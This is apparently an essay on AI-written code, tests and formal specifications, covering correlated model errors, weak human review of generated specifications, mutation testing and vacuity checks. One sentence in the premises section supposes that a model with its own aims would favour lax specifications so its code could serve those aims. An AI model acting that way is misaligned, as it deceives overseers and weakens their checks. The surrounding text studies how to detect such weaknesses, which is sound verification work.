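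A single problem about missiles and geometry may not be typical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then calculated how much a majority vote should improve results if programs failed independently, and compared this with the improvement they observed. Groups of three programs from one model achieved 27% of the expected improvement, and groups from different models achieved 44%. Asking for unconventional solutions hardly helped. The best pairing of models produced a correct program 97% of the time, slightly less than the 98% for the stronger of the two models alone.

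These figures may understate how much the programs had in common. The researchers read the faulty code and found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying flaw. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failed tests, but most relied on the same wrong shortcut.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

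Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who both got an exam question wrong would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. But comparing pairs of models is still informative. On the four-option questions, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by only about two percentage points, while each standard deviation of extra accuracy in one of the models raised it by more than five.

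Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore measured only the agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each with other developers' models in its band, and found that this excess agreement rose with accuracy.

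They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge with no answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code, where stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. The kinds of mistake may explain the difference. Their weaker models often made the same crude errors, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, which the strongest models avoided. On multiple-choice tests, some questions that strong models still get wrong may have errors in the answer key, so several good models would agree on the same "wrong" answer. Programs written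 by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs, and this is the case that matters most when one model writes both the code and the specification.

Research from 2026 shows that shared failures persist in newer models, but not whether they are becoming more or less common. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11%. The excess remained when the group included only one model per provider. The models could have been wrong in different ways, so this shows that they fail on the same questions, but not that they share a misreading.

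### Whether a different model helps

The obvious remedy is to have another company's model write the check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve less than people expect. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and accept false claims at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. If their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

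p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read judgements from the internal activity of 15 models. For one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, the formula gives a joint error of 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Halving one model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the joint error to 2.9%, so a more accurate checker from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

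The measured results fit this. With that type of classifier, switching to a different model family reduced joint errors from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, but with another type it raised them from 8.4% to 8.9%. The study covers true-or-false claims rather than specifications. A specification can be wrong in many ways, so two models might make the same error less often.

Company names are a crude guide to how differently two models behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the difference from the models' writing, by testing how well pairs of their answers compress together. Models whose answers had less structure in common shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of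 similar ability, which is a useful improvement but still far short of independence.

### Where the shared errors come from

A program and its check can share an error for several reasons, each with a different remedy. Both may come from the same ambiguous request. The model may write both in one conversation, so that the check inherits whatever the model assumed while coding. Both may come from the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Even if different models write them, those models may have learned the same mistake from the same training data.

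| Source of the shared error | Fresh session of the same model | Different model | Different person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ambiguous request | Remains | Remains, though the model may read it differently | Removed if the person knows or finds out what the user wanted |
| The same conversation | Removed if the session doesn't receive the code or notes | Removed on the same condition | Removed on the same condition |
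| The same weights | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| The same training data | Remains | Reduced at best | Largely removed, though people have common misconceptions too |

A fresh session is the easiest of these to set up, and it works best when the code is left out of it, because tests written after faulty code tend to repeat its faults. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had a model review them. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there. The difference between the fresh session and the single review was not statistically significant.

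*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of a fresh session with a different model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, and tests for them. The researchers then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected. Sonnet's original tests detected 85.1% on average. Tests by a fresh Sonnet session, which worked first from the specification and then from the code, detected 95.4%. Tests that GPT-5.5 wrote in the same way detected 85.1%, no more than Sonnet's original tests.

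This experiment does not measure shared misreadings, however, because Sonnet's programs were all correct. The original tests left some behaviour out. In the document service, for example, they never checked that a repeated payment counts as a repeat even if the user has logged in again. The fresh session also had a separate budget and instructions to look for gaps, so some of its advantage may come from extra work. It used nearly twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5. Sion and April used only one model from each company, so they cannot separate the effect of changing company from that of changing ability.

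None of these experiments separates the effect of shared weights from that of shared training data, because models from different companies differ in both. The errors that remain after changing the model could come from common data, similar training methods, or the difficulty of the problem itself. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that difficulty accounts for some of them, since programs written by different students also failed on the same inputs.

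People's errors are probably less alike than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while studies of human forecasters typically find 0.1 to 0.3. These figures are for forecasting rather than programming, and the human ones come from other research, but the difference is large.

An ambiguous request is the hardest source of shared errors to remove, because everyone who works from it faces the same ambiguity. Differences between programs written from the request can sometimes reveal the problem. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements made programs vary more, both between models and between attempts by one model, and recommends treating a large difference in behaviour as a sign that the requirement needs clarifying. A developer who sees attempts at Lahiri's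 request to remove duplicates split between the two readings knows to ask the user which is right. But comparing attempts won't reveal the ambiguity if they all follow the more usual reading.

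## The case that AI-written specifications remove the human check

If every attempt at a program follows the same misreading of a request, only someone who knows what the user wanted can catch it. In specification-driven development, that person's best opportunity is the specification, because the code and tests follow from it. The worry is that this opportunity largely disappears when a model writes the specification as well. Put together from points that several writers make, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

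1. Checking code against a specification is a safeguard only because a person's intent has entered the specification.
2. If a model writes the specification from a short request, it guesses at whatever the request leaves out.
3. Approving a specification is a weaker check on those guesses than writing the specification would be.
4. Therefore, when code passes its checks, this no longer shows that the software does what anyone wanted.

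Suppose the owner of the shop in the earlier example asks a model for 10% off large orders. If she wrote the rule herself, she would have to decide what "large" means, and she might look up the shop's advertised offer, which covers orders of €100 or more. The model writes "orders over €100 get 10% off", and she finds this reasonable and approves it. The code can then pass its tests and be proved to follow the rule, yet still charge the wrong price for an order of exactly €100.

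Pesce (2026), in *Defending the Loop*, supports the first premise by arguing, as Lahiri does, that only the person who wanted the software can judge its specification. Pesce adds that programmers used to read specifications sceptically and would laugh at nonsense before building it. Agents usually just build it, which leaves the author as the "last sceptical reader". If a model writes the specification, the only sceptical reader left is whoever approves the draft.

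For the second premise, *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) argues that AI turns ambiguity into "executable behavior", because one reading of an unclear requirement can spread quickly through the code, tests and documentation. But how much a model has to guess depends on the information it has. The paper cites an experiment on regulatory requirements in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it was given whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. A model with access to the shop's advertisements might get the discount right.

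A model with its own aims would have another reason to favour a lax specification, which would leave more room for code that served those aims.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third is about how well people review, which researchers can test. The conclusion also depends on how weak a check approval is. If reviewers catch most wrong guesses, a pass is still good evidence, though weaker than before.

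### Whether reviewers keep up

Reviewers can only catch a wrong guess if they read it. Böckeler, who found Spec Kit's documents tedious, counted eight files for a single specification. She gave up on the feature before the agent finished it, and thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running the tool and reviewing its output. The documents were also imprecise despite their length. One of the user stories Kiro wrote for her small bug required a function to "handle edge cases gracefully", a requirement that hardly any program would clearly violate.

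That is one engineer's experience with early versions of two tools. Researchers have much more data on code review, where AI has already increased the amount people have to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

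| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and, with more to review, gave less to each pull request, although a silent approval may follow a careful reading. In a given month, the same author's AI-written and other changes were about equally likely to get a human review, so reviewers weren't singling out AI code for less attention.

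The thinner review caused no visible damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to more bug fixes in the following two weeks. Perhaps the lost reviews had been catching few problems. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, and they are particularly poor at detecting a misunderstood requirement. Developers reverse a change when they notice something is wrong, and a shop could charge the wrong price on €100 orders for months before anyone noticed.

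Public projects show a similar but less clear trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

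None of these figures concerns specifications. A specification is often shorter than its code, and a team might give it the attention it no longer gives to code. But a model can produce long specifications as easily as long programs, so a team that asks for a specification with every change could soon have the same backlog.

### How accurately people judge formal specifications

Careful readers also approve faulty specifications. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with a game of capture the flag on a grid, where a blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home without running into red opponents. Participants saw the starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether no plan could meet it, or whether it was too weak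 to rule out losing plans.

The 62 participants, some trained in formal methods, judged 30 specifications each and were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the collection were valid, so a person who called every one valid would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on the valid specifications and worst on those that allowed blue to lose, which they misjudged more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a single losing plan was enough to make the specification invalid.

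Participants earned money for each correct answer. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications appeared as formulas, decision trees or English text. Participants preferred the English, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), found an average accuracy of 65%. Active-learning exercises didn't significantly improve accuracy, with or without feedback.

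Programmers also had trouble judging specifications for ordinary code, which is more familiar work for them than planning a robot's route. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and a postcondition that an OpenAI model had written. The programmers could assume the function was correct and had to decide whether the postcondition described it correctly. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

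One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. 92% of the programmers who saw its correct postcondition accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The error showed up only if a shared element appeared more than once in the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the incorrect postcondition required [1, 1].

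English comments explaining the postcondition didn't help overall. When the comment left out part of what the postcondition required, programmers were less accurate than with no comment (54% versus 63%) but more confident. This is a concern for tools that show users an English summary of a formal specification. Programmers who caught an incorrect postcondition took longer on average (123 seconds) than those who accepted one (97 seconds), and reviewers with a backlog may not spend the extra time.

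Review at this level of accuracy adds little. Suppose that one specification in ten is wrong and that reviewers have the accuracy Kaufman and Murali measured. They would approve 51% of the wrong specifications and 74% of the correct ones. About 7% of the approved specifications would therefore be wrong, compared with 10% before review, and reviewers would have sent back about a quarter of the correct ones.

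All the incorrect postconditions in this experiment rejected some right answers, which a team would often discover by running correct code against them. Weak specifications cause no such failures. In one of the paper's examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A model wrote a postcondition that checked only the cases in which the function returned "true", so a program that always returns "false" would satisfy it. The programmers in the experiment also rated how completely each postcondition captured its function. Kaufman and Murali take the results as a sign that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but for correct postconditions the ratings correlated at only 0.18 with the number of bugs the postcondition could detect. Developers who judge completeness this poorly would miss many weak specifications.

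### Judging examples instead of rules

These experiments show that approval is a weak check, but they don't show that it is weaker than writing the specification yourself, because none of the participants wrote one. People who write their own specifications also leave things out. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, participants who filled in the longest template still produced programs that failed about a third of the held-out tests.

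The study closest to a direct comparison gives some evidence against the third premise. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers to find the correct program among five that a model had suggested. With one tool, the programmers just read and ran the programs. A second tool first showed them two model-written tests and asked whether each was right. A third showed the same tests without the expected outputs, which the programmers had to supply. Both test-based tools then removed the programs that contradicted the programmers' answers.

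| What the programmer did first | Tasks completed correctly | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 45 |
| Judged two tests | 84% | 28 |
| Supplied the outputs for two tests | 64% | 30 |

Judging the tests helped significantly. People who judged outputs did better than people who wrote them, but not by a statistically significant margin. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test expecting 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3.

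That result can also support the premise. The people who accepted 0 may have done so partly because the model had already proposed it, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that these people might not have noticed if the model had proposed 3 instead. On another task, however, the model's tests were wrong and everyone who judged them noticed. The function was supposed to accept only lower-case words joined by an underscore, but one test expected it to accept "Hello_world".

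The study was small, and the second and third tools also left people with fewer programs to choose from. But the contrast with the experiments on formal specifications is plausible, because deciding whether one output is right for one input is easier than deciding whether a general rule is right for every input. A shop owner who might readily approve "orders over €100" could well object to a test in which an order of exactly €100 costs €100.

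The drawback of examples is that each one specifies the correct result for only one case, so someone has to choose the cases that matter. Fakhoury and colleagues' tool starts with the test that divides the model's suggested programs most evenly, because either answer from the user then eliminates many of them. If every program charges €100 for a €100 order, no test of that order divides them, so this rule gives no reason to ask the user about it.

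### Faults in human specifications

An obvious objection is that people write bad specifications too. Pesce describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke apart in June 1996, 37 seconds after its main engine ignited. Its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number to 16 bits, and the number was too large. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, where the value could never get that large, so they deliberately left the conversion unprotected. Nobody had added Ariane 5's flight path to the specification. Pesce argues that the code would have passed a formal check, because it did what its specification required.

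It isn't clear that people write better specifications than current models do. When Yang and colleagues tested specifications in Rocq, the experts' specifications passed only slightly more often than the best model's, although difficult proofs caused most of the failures. If models come to make fewer errors than people, requiring people to write the specifications could make software worse.

The reply is that who wrote the specification affects how likely someone is to notice errors, as well as how many there are. Code built from a faulty specification will usually repeat the fault, whoever wrote the specification. But if a person writes the specification and a model builds from it, the model provides a second check and may detect that "orders over €100" conflicts with the shop's advertised offer. A model is less likely to detect a wrong guess in a specification it generated, since one model's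 outputs tend to share errors. The person who approves the draft could check it instead, but the experiments on review suggest that people often do this badly.

It also matters who made the decision. A shop owner who mistakenly writes "over" has at least considered where the limit should be, and she may remember the right answer when someone asks. If the model chose "over", no one at the shop may have realized there was a choice.

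### What a draft reveals and what it omits

A draft can also make people think of requirements they had missed. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study by Eitan Farchi of IBM Research, provides evidence of this, along with a warning. Farchi wrote rules for bank transfers in English with some simple mathematics. Each account belongs to one user. A transfer moves an amount from one account to another if the first has enough money, and otherwise does nothing. Farchi wanted to prove that no transfer changes the total amount of money in the bank.

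When Farchi asked ChatGPT for a proof, it first pointed out problems with the statement. For example, the formula added up the accounts instead of their balances, and "amount of money" needed a definition. Farchi then planned to check the total while the program ran, and asked what he would need to observe to be sure the check covered every relevant case. ChatGPT listed five conditions, including transfers that fail for lack of funds and several transfers in quick succession. Farchi reviewed and adopted the list. He also reports that the model proposed correct properties he had not stated.

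ChatGPT later rewrote the transfer rules in Z, a formal notation for specifications. The new version named a user and an account for each side of a transfer but did not require the account to belong to that user, so a user could have transferred money out of somebody else's account. The proof did not reveal this, because the total stays the same whoever owns the money. Farchi found the omission on review and restored the condition.

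Human review succeeded there, but Farchi had the advantage of having already written his own rules, which required the user to own the account, so he could compare the draft with them. Someone who had asked for "a bank transfer feature" and received only the Z version would have had to notice that something was missing. Weak specifications are weak because of omissions, which are much harder for a reader to see than anything the model adds to the draft.

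Even with this care, the published rules don't require the two accounts to be different. Suppose someone transfers €30 from an account containing €100 to the same account. A program that calculates both new balances before storing either will get €70 and €130. It stores €70, then replaces it with €130, leaving €30 too much in the account. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the two accounts are separate. Farchi's check of the total would catch the error, but only if a test run included such a transfer.

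### Reading the specification instead of the code

Farchi's main claim is that people can review the specification instead of the code. When he added scheduled and recurring transfers, the generated Python program grew from 106 lines to 265, but the statement that the total amount of money never changes stayed the same, and so did its proof. A reviewer can understand that statement even if they would struggle to follow the program.

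But that sentence is only a small part of the specification. A program that ignores every request also keeps the total constant, as does one that sends every payment to the wrong account. Only the other rules exclude these programs, and those rules grew when Farchi added scheduled transfers. He also noticed that once specifications were longer than a few pages, the model sometimes silently dropped parts of them.

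Farchi acknowledges that nobody proved the code follows the specification, and that the study had no independent reviewer or comparison group. He judged the code by its output and by automatic checks while it ran. The study shows that one expert could work this way on a small problem with an unusually convenient property, but not that reading specifications catches as many errors as reading code.

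In *Prediction* (2025), computer scientist Martin Kleppmann notes that the verified operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C by 2009, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Writing a specification is far easier than writing such a proof. If AI takes over the proofs, Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He thinks AI could help here too, by translating between formal notation and English, and he considers the risk of losing something in translation "manageable".

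The evidence on review gives some reason to doubt that human review is a sufficient check, since explanations in English did not help people judge formal statements, and incomplete explanations may have misled them. Kleppmann's point about effort also partly supports the argument. If specifications take little work to write compared with the proofs that AI now provides, people can write the important parts themselves.

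### When the middle specifications need no trust

Large programs contain more specifications than people can write or read. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds formally verified systems, argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that people often don't have to write or read them all. His argument applies when a team proves a whole system correct as a unit, from the application down to the hardware.

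Such a system has several layers. An application is written in a programming language, a compiler translates it into machine instructions, and a processor executes them. Between each pair of layers is a specification that one layer must meet and the other relies on. These intermediate specifications can be very long. Chlipala contrasts a book-length definition of a programming language with a one-page description of a small but important program.

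He gives the example of a program that tries to read the 101st element of a list of 100. The application's author might assume that the language returns a safe default value. The compiler's author might assume that programs never do this, and that the compiler may do anything if one does. If separate teams verified the two layers against different definitions, both proofs could succeed and the finished system could still misbehave. A single proof covering both layers will fail where the two assumptions conflict.

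The same reasoning applies to components within a program. Suppose an auction program has to announce the highest bid, and does so by sorting the bids and taking the last one. If a model writes a specification for the sorting component that requires only ascending order, the proof of the whole program fails, because a list of zeros would satisfy it and the last element would not be the highest bid. If the specification instead requires the last element to be the largest bid, the proof can succeed. That specification still doesn't fully describe sorting, but it covers everything the auction program needs.

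In a proof of this kind, the intermediate specifications are only steps towards the main theorem. People have to trust only the top specification, which describes what the system should do, and the bottom one, which describes whatever the lowest layer depends on. Chlipala and his collaborators have written a single proof covering all the digital parts of a light bulb controlled over the internet. A later project verified the software of a garage-door opener that responds only to the holder of a secret key.

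This is a good answer to the worry about intermediate specifications, since a model could write thousands of them and nobody would need to approve any. However, it protects only what the top specification mentions. If the auction's specification doesn't require bids to stay secret until the end, a carelessly written intermediate specification could let them leak, and the proof would still succeed. Chlipala accepts that there may still be flaws the main theorem doesn't cover, and that getting the top specification right is still difficult.

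The user's intent enters at the top specification, so the argument about AI-written specifications applies fully there. Chlipala's approach can reduce the amount that people have to read, perhaps to a page, and the experiments on review suggest that this would help. Few teams can use it yet, because most software runs on compilers, libraries and hardware that nobody has verified together.

### How much software has a short specification

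Mathematics offers the best example of a short statement that governs a very long proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>

Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof of the theorem to know what it proves. A reader needs to check only that the formal statement matches the theorem as ordinarily stated and that the proof uses no improper assumptions. It wouldn't matter much if a model had written the formal statement, because people have known the theorem for more than three centuries and could compare the two in a minute. The formal statement also includes everything needed to pose the question of whether the theorem is true, though mathematicians may also want the proof to be elegant or enlightening.

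Some software has a specification nearly as good, but many short statements about software cover only part of what users want.

| Software | A short statement about it | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting function | The output is in ascending order and has the same elements as the input, each as often | Speed |
| Compression library | Decompressing compressed data returns the original | Whether files get smaller, and whether other programs can read them |
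| Bank transfers | No transfer changes the total amount of money | Whether the money reaches the right account |
| Trading system | No trade breaks the fund's written limits | Whether the trades are any good |
| Photo-sharing app | None | Nearly everything |

Pesce gives the example of a trading system for an investment fund, whose mandate limits, for example, borrowing and how much the fund may put into one company. Pesce argues that a formal version could prevent a trading agent from ever breaking those limits, and that the mandate would still be about a page long, which a trustee can read. The trustee's reading would be a real human check, even if a model had written all the other specifications in the system. But it would cover only the limits, and a fund can lose a lot of money without breaking any of them.

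Nobody seems to have measured how much software has a short and complete specification. The most likely candidates are components with a precise job, such as sorting functions, and programs that must behave exactly like an existing one. Most applications are more like the photo-sharing app, whose users care about who can see a photo, what happens to copies when someone deletes the original, and whether a blocked person can still find the photo through a friend's album. No theorem about sharing photos existed before the app, so a model's draft specification can only be compared with what the app's users want.

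## Ways to find out whether a specification still constrains the code

Careful readers often approve weak specifications, so a team has good reason to test a specification as well as read it. One way is to check incorrect programs against it and count how many it rejects. *Mutation testing* does this with mutants, which are deliberately broken copies of a program. Engineers originally used it to judge test suites. A tool makes one small change to the code, such as replacing ">" with "≥" or deleting a line, and reruns the tests. If any test fails, the suite has rejected the mutant; otherwise the mutant survives, and someone has to work out why.

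### Four wrong sorting programs

The same test works on a specification. For the input [3, 1, 3], a sorting program should return [1, 3, 3]. The table shows four programs that return a wrong result, and whether each of three specifications accepts it.

| Wrong program | Output | Ascending | Ascending, same length as the input | Ascending, same elements, each as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | [] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
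| Repeats the smallest element | [1, 1, 1] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Drops duplicates | [1, 3] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Leaves the list unsorted | [3, 1, 3] | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Mutation score | | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The surviving mutants are more useful than the scores. For example, an author who sees [1, 1, 1] pass the middle specification can tell that it doesn't relate the output's elements to the input's.

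A weak or wrong specification can still score high. If all four mutants had left the list out of order, a specification requiring only ascending order would have scored 100%. The score also depends on the input, because on [1, 2, 3] the programs that drop duplicates or leave the list unchanged both give the right answer. Changing the last specification to require strictly ascending order would also give a perfect score, but it would reject correctly sorted lists with duplicates, so a tester has to check that right answers still pass.

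### Mutants of verified programs

With a formal specification, a verifier replaces the test run and tries to prove that each mutant satisfies the specification. If it succeeds, the specification permits whatever the mutant does. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs, ten of them modelled on fixes for real bugs. The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, the verifier rejected 82% of a program's mutants.

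The main drawback is the time people spend examining the 30,459 survivors. Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original. In a sorting program, for example, changing ">" to "≥" may only make it swap equal numbers. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 survivors from 24 files, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 77 pointed to weak specifications, 157 were equivalent to the original program, and 50 remained unclear.

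The 77 survivors came from just five weak specifications, four of them written by models. Three of the five allowed an empty list as the answer to a question about two lists, the same flaw that Lahiri described in GPT-4's specification for common elements. Another, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a program that changed nothing would pass.

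A rejected mutant can mislead as well, because a proof may fail for reasons unrelated to the specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of letters. A model's specification required only that a lower-case letter become *some* capital letter, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into Q would satisfy it. An earlier scoring method, which measures the share of 33 mutants whose proofs fail, gave this specification 0.36 and an exact one 0.94. Even an empty specification scored 0.09, because the verifier could not prove a routine range check in some of the mutants.

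### Altering the answers

A tester can also alter the program's output instead of its code. The specification should accept an input paired with the correct output and reject the same input paired with an altered output. Lahiri points out that this works before anyone has written the program.

Misu and colleagues tested Java specifications that a verifier had already accepted. They changed each correct answer in up to five ways, such as adding 1 or replacing it with 0, and used the verifier to prove whether the specification allowed the changed answer. Only 35.6% of the specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Coding agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks when they received scores from this test as feedback. The scores are a rough guide, though, because the tool's verdict matched that of two programmers on only 67 of the 100 specifications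 they rated by hand.

Whether testing exposes a weak specification depends largely on which wrong answers the tester tries. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task that asks for pairs of numbers with no common divisor except 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that checked only that the two numbers weren't both even, so it would reject (2, 4) but accept (3, 6). To find such cases, the method in *SpecRL* (2026) has a model propose plausible mistakes, such as off-by-one results. A tool in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) takes a program the verifier has accepted and adds tests that should fail. If the verifier still reports success, the model must revise its work.

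This method also requires a source of correct answers. Misu and colleagues ran a reference program and took its outputs as correct. If the reference were the faulty discount program, the method would treat €100 as the right price for a €100 order and penalise a specification that required €90.

### Planted bugs and real ones

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta uses mutants to produce new tests. A model reads about a past privacy bug and plants similar bugs in other code. The system then prompts the model to judge whether each mutant behaves differently from the original, and prompts it again to write a test that passes on the current code and fails on the mutant.

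In the last two months of 2024, the system ran on 10,795 classes (units of code) from Meta's Android software. It generated 9,095 mutants that the existing tests did not catch, classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour, and wrote 571 tests. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, although they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 covered no new lines of code, so a team that judged tests by line coverage would have discarded them. Because every test had to pass on the current code, the system can guard against new bugs but cannot expose existing ones, and its tests may even preserve them.

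Mutants also become less useful as a test once a team has used them to make repairs. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work. After they repaired the checks, none of 209 mutants passed. When they created new kinds of mutant without changing the checks again, 23.3% of those passed. The earlier result had mainly shown that the repairs dealt with faults the team already knew about.

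Bugs that a project has already fixed make more realistic test faults. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, an August 2026 article from a testing company, describes undoing old bug fixes and running AI-written tests on the product with and without each bug. For one requirement, a suite of 20 tests and a suite of five both looked professional and passed on the working version, but only one suite detected the restored bug. Part of the work is finding suitable bugs, since about half the candidates made no observable difference when the team restored them. The experiment covered only two requirements for one product, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often AI-written tests miss bugs.

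### Checks for vacuity

A vacuity check looks for specifications that any code would satisfy and for proofs that succeed for the wrong reason. It doesn't require mutants or known right answers. Hardware engineers have used such checks since the 1990s, when researchers at IBM found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design.

The easiest check is to look for missing postconditions. Of the 14,936 verified specifications that Misu and colleagues collected, 22.7% had none. A commercial verifier described in Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* warns about rules whose assumptions no case can meet and assertions that are always true. The second warning would apply to the postcondition requiring a Java integer to lie between the smallest and largest Java integers.

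Mei and Douglas (*Beyond LLM Judge*, 2026) check Lean proofs by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary statement. If the same proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict one another. They added this check after a theorem about a special function passed a review in which one model translated it into English and another compared the translation with the source. The translation was accurate, but two of the theorem's assumptions could not both be true.

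Mei and Douglas combined the vacuity check with model review and numerical tests on 471 statements from their own project. Of the 105 statements that passed, five were wrong (4.8%), compared with 28 of the 178 that GPT-5.5 accepted on its own (15.7%). The combined method also raised many more false alarms, flagging 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. These figures don't show how much the vacuity check contributed.

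Another approach is to record which parts of the code and specification a proof relies on. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives the example of a search program with a proof that it never reads outside its array. The proof doesn't rely on the lines that return the answer, so the program would still verify if they were changed to return anything else. On four Dafny codebases, this analysis increased total verification time by 20% to 73%, although the typical proof took about as long as before. About three-quarters of its warnings concerned unnecessary assumptions or assertions. The most serious problem it found was a contradiction in Dafny's background rules, which Dafny's developers have since fixed. The analysis can miss gaps because the solver sometimes lists facts that the proof didn't need.

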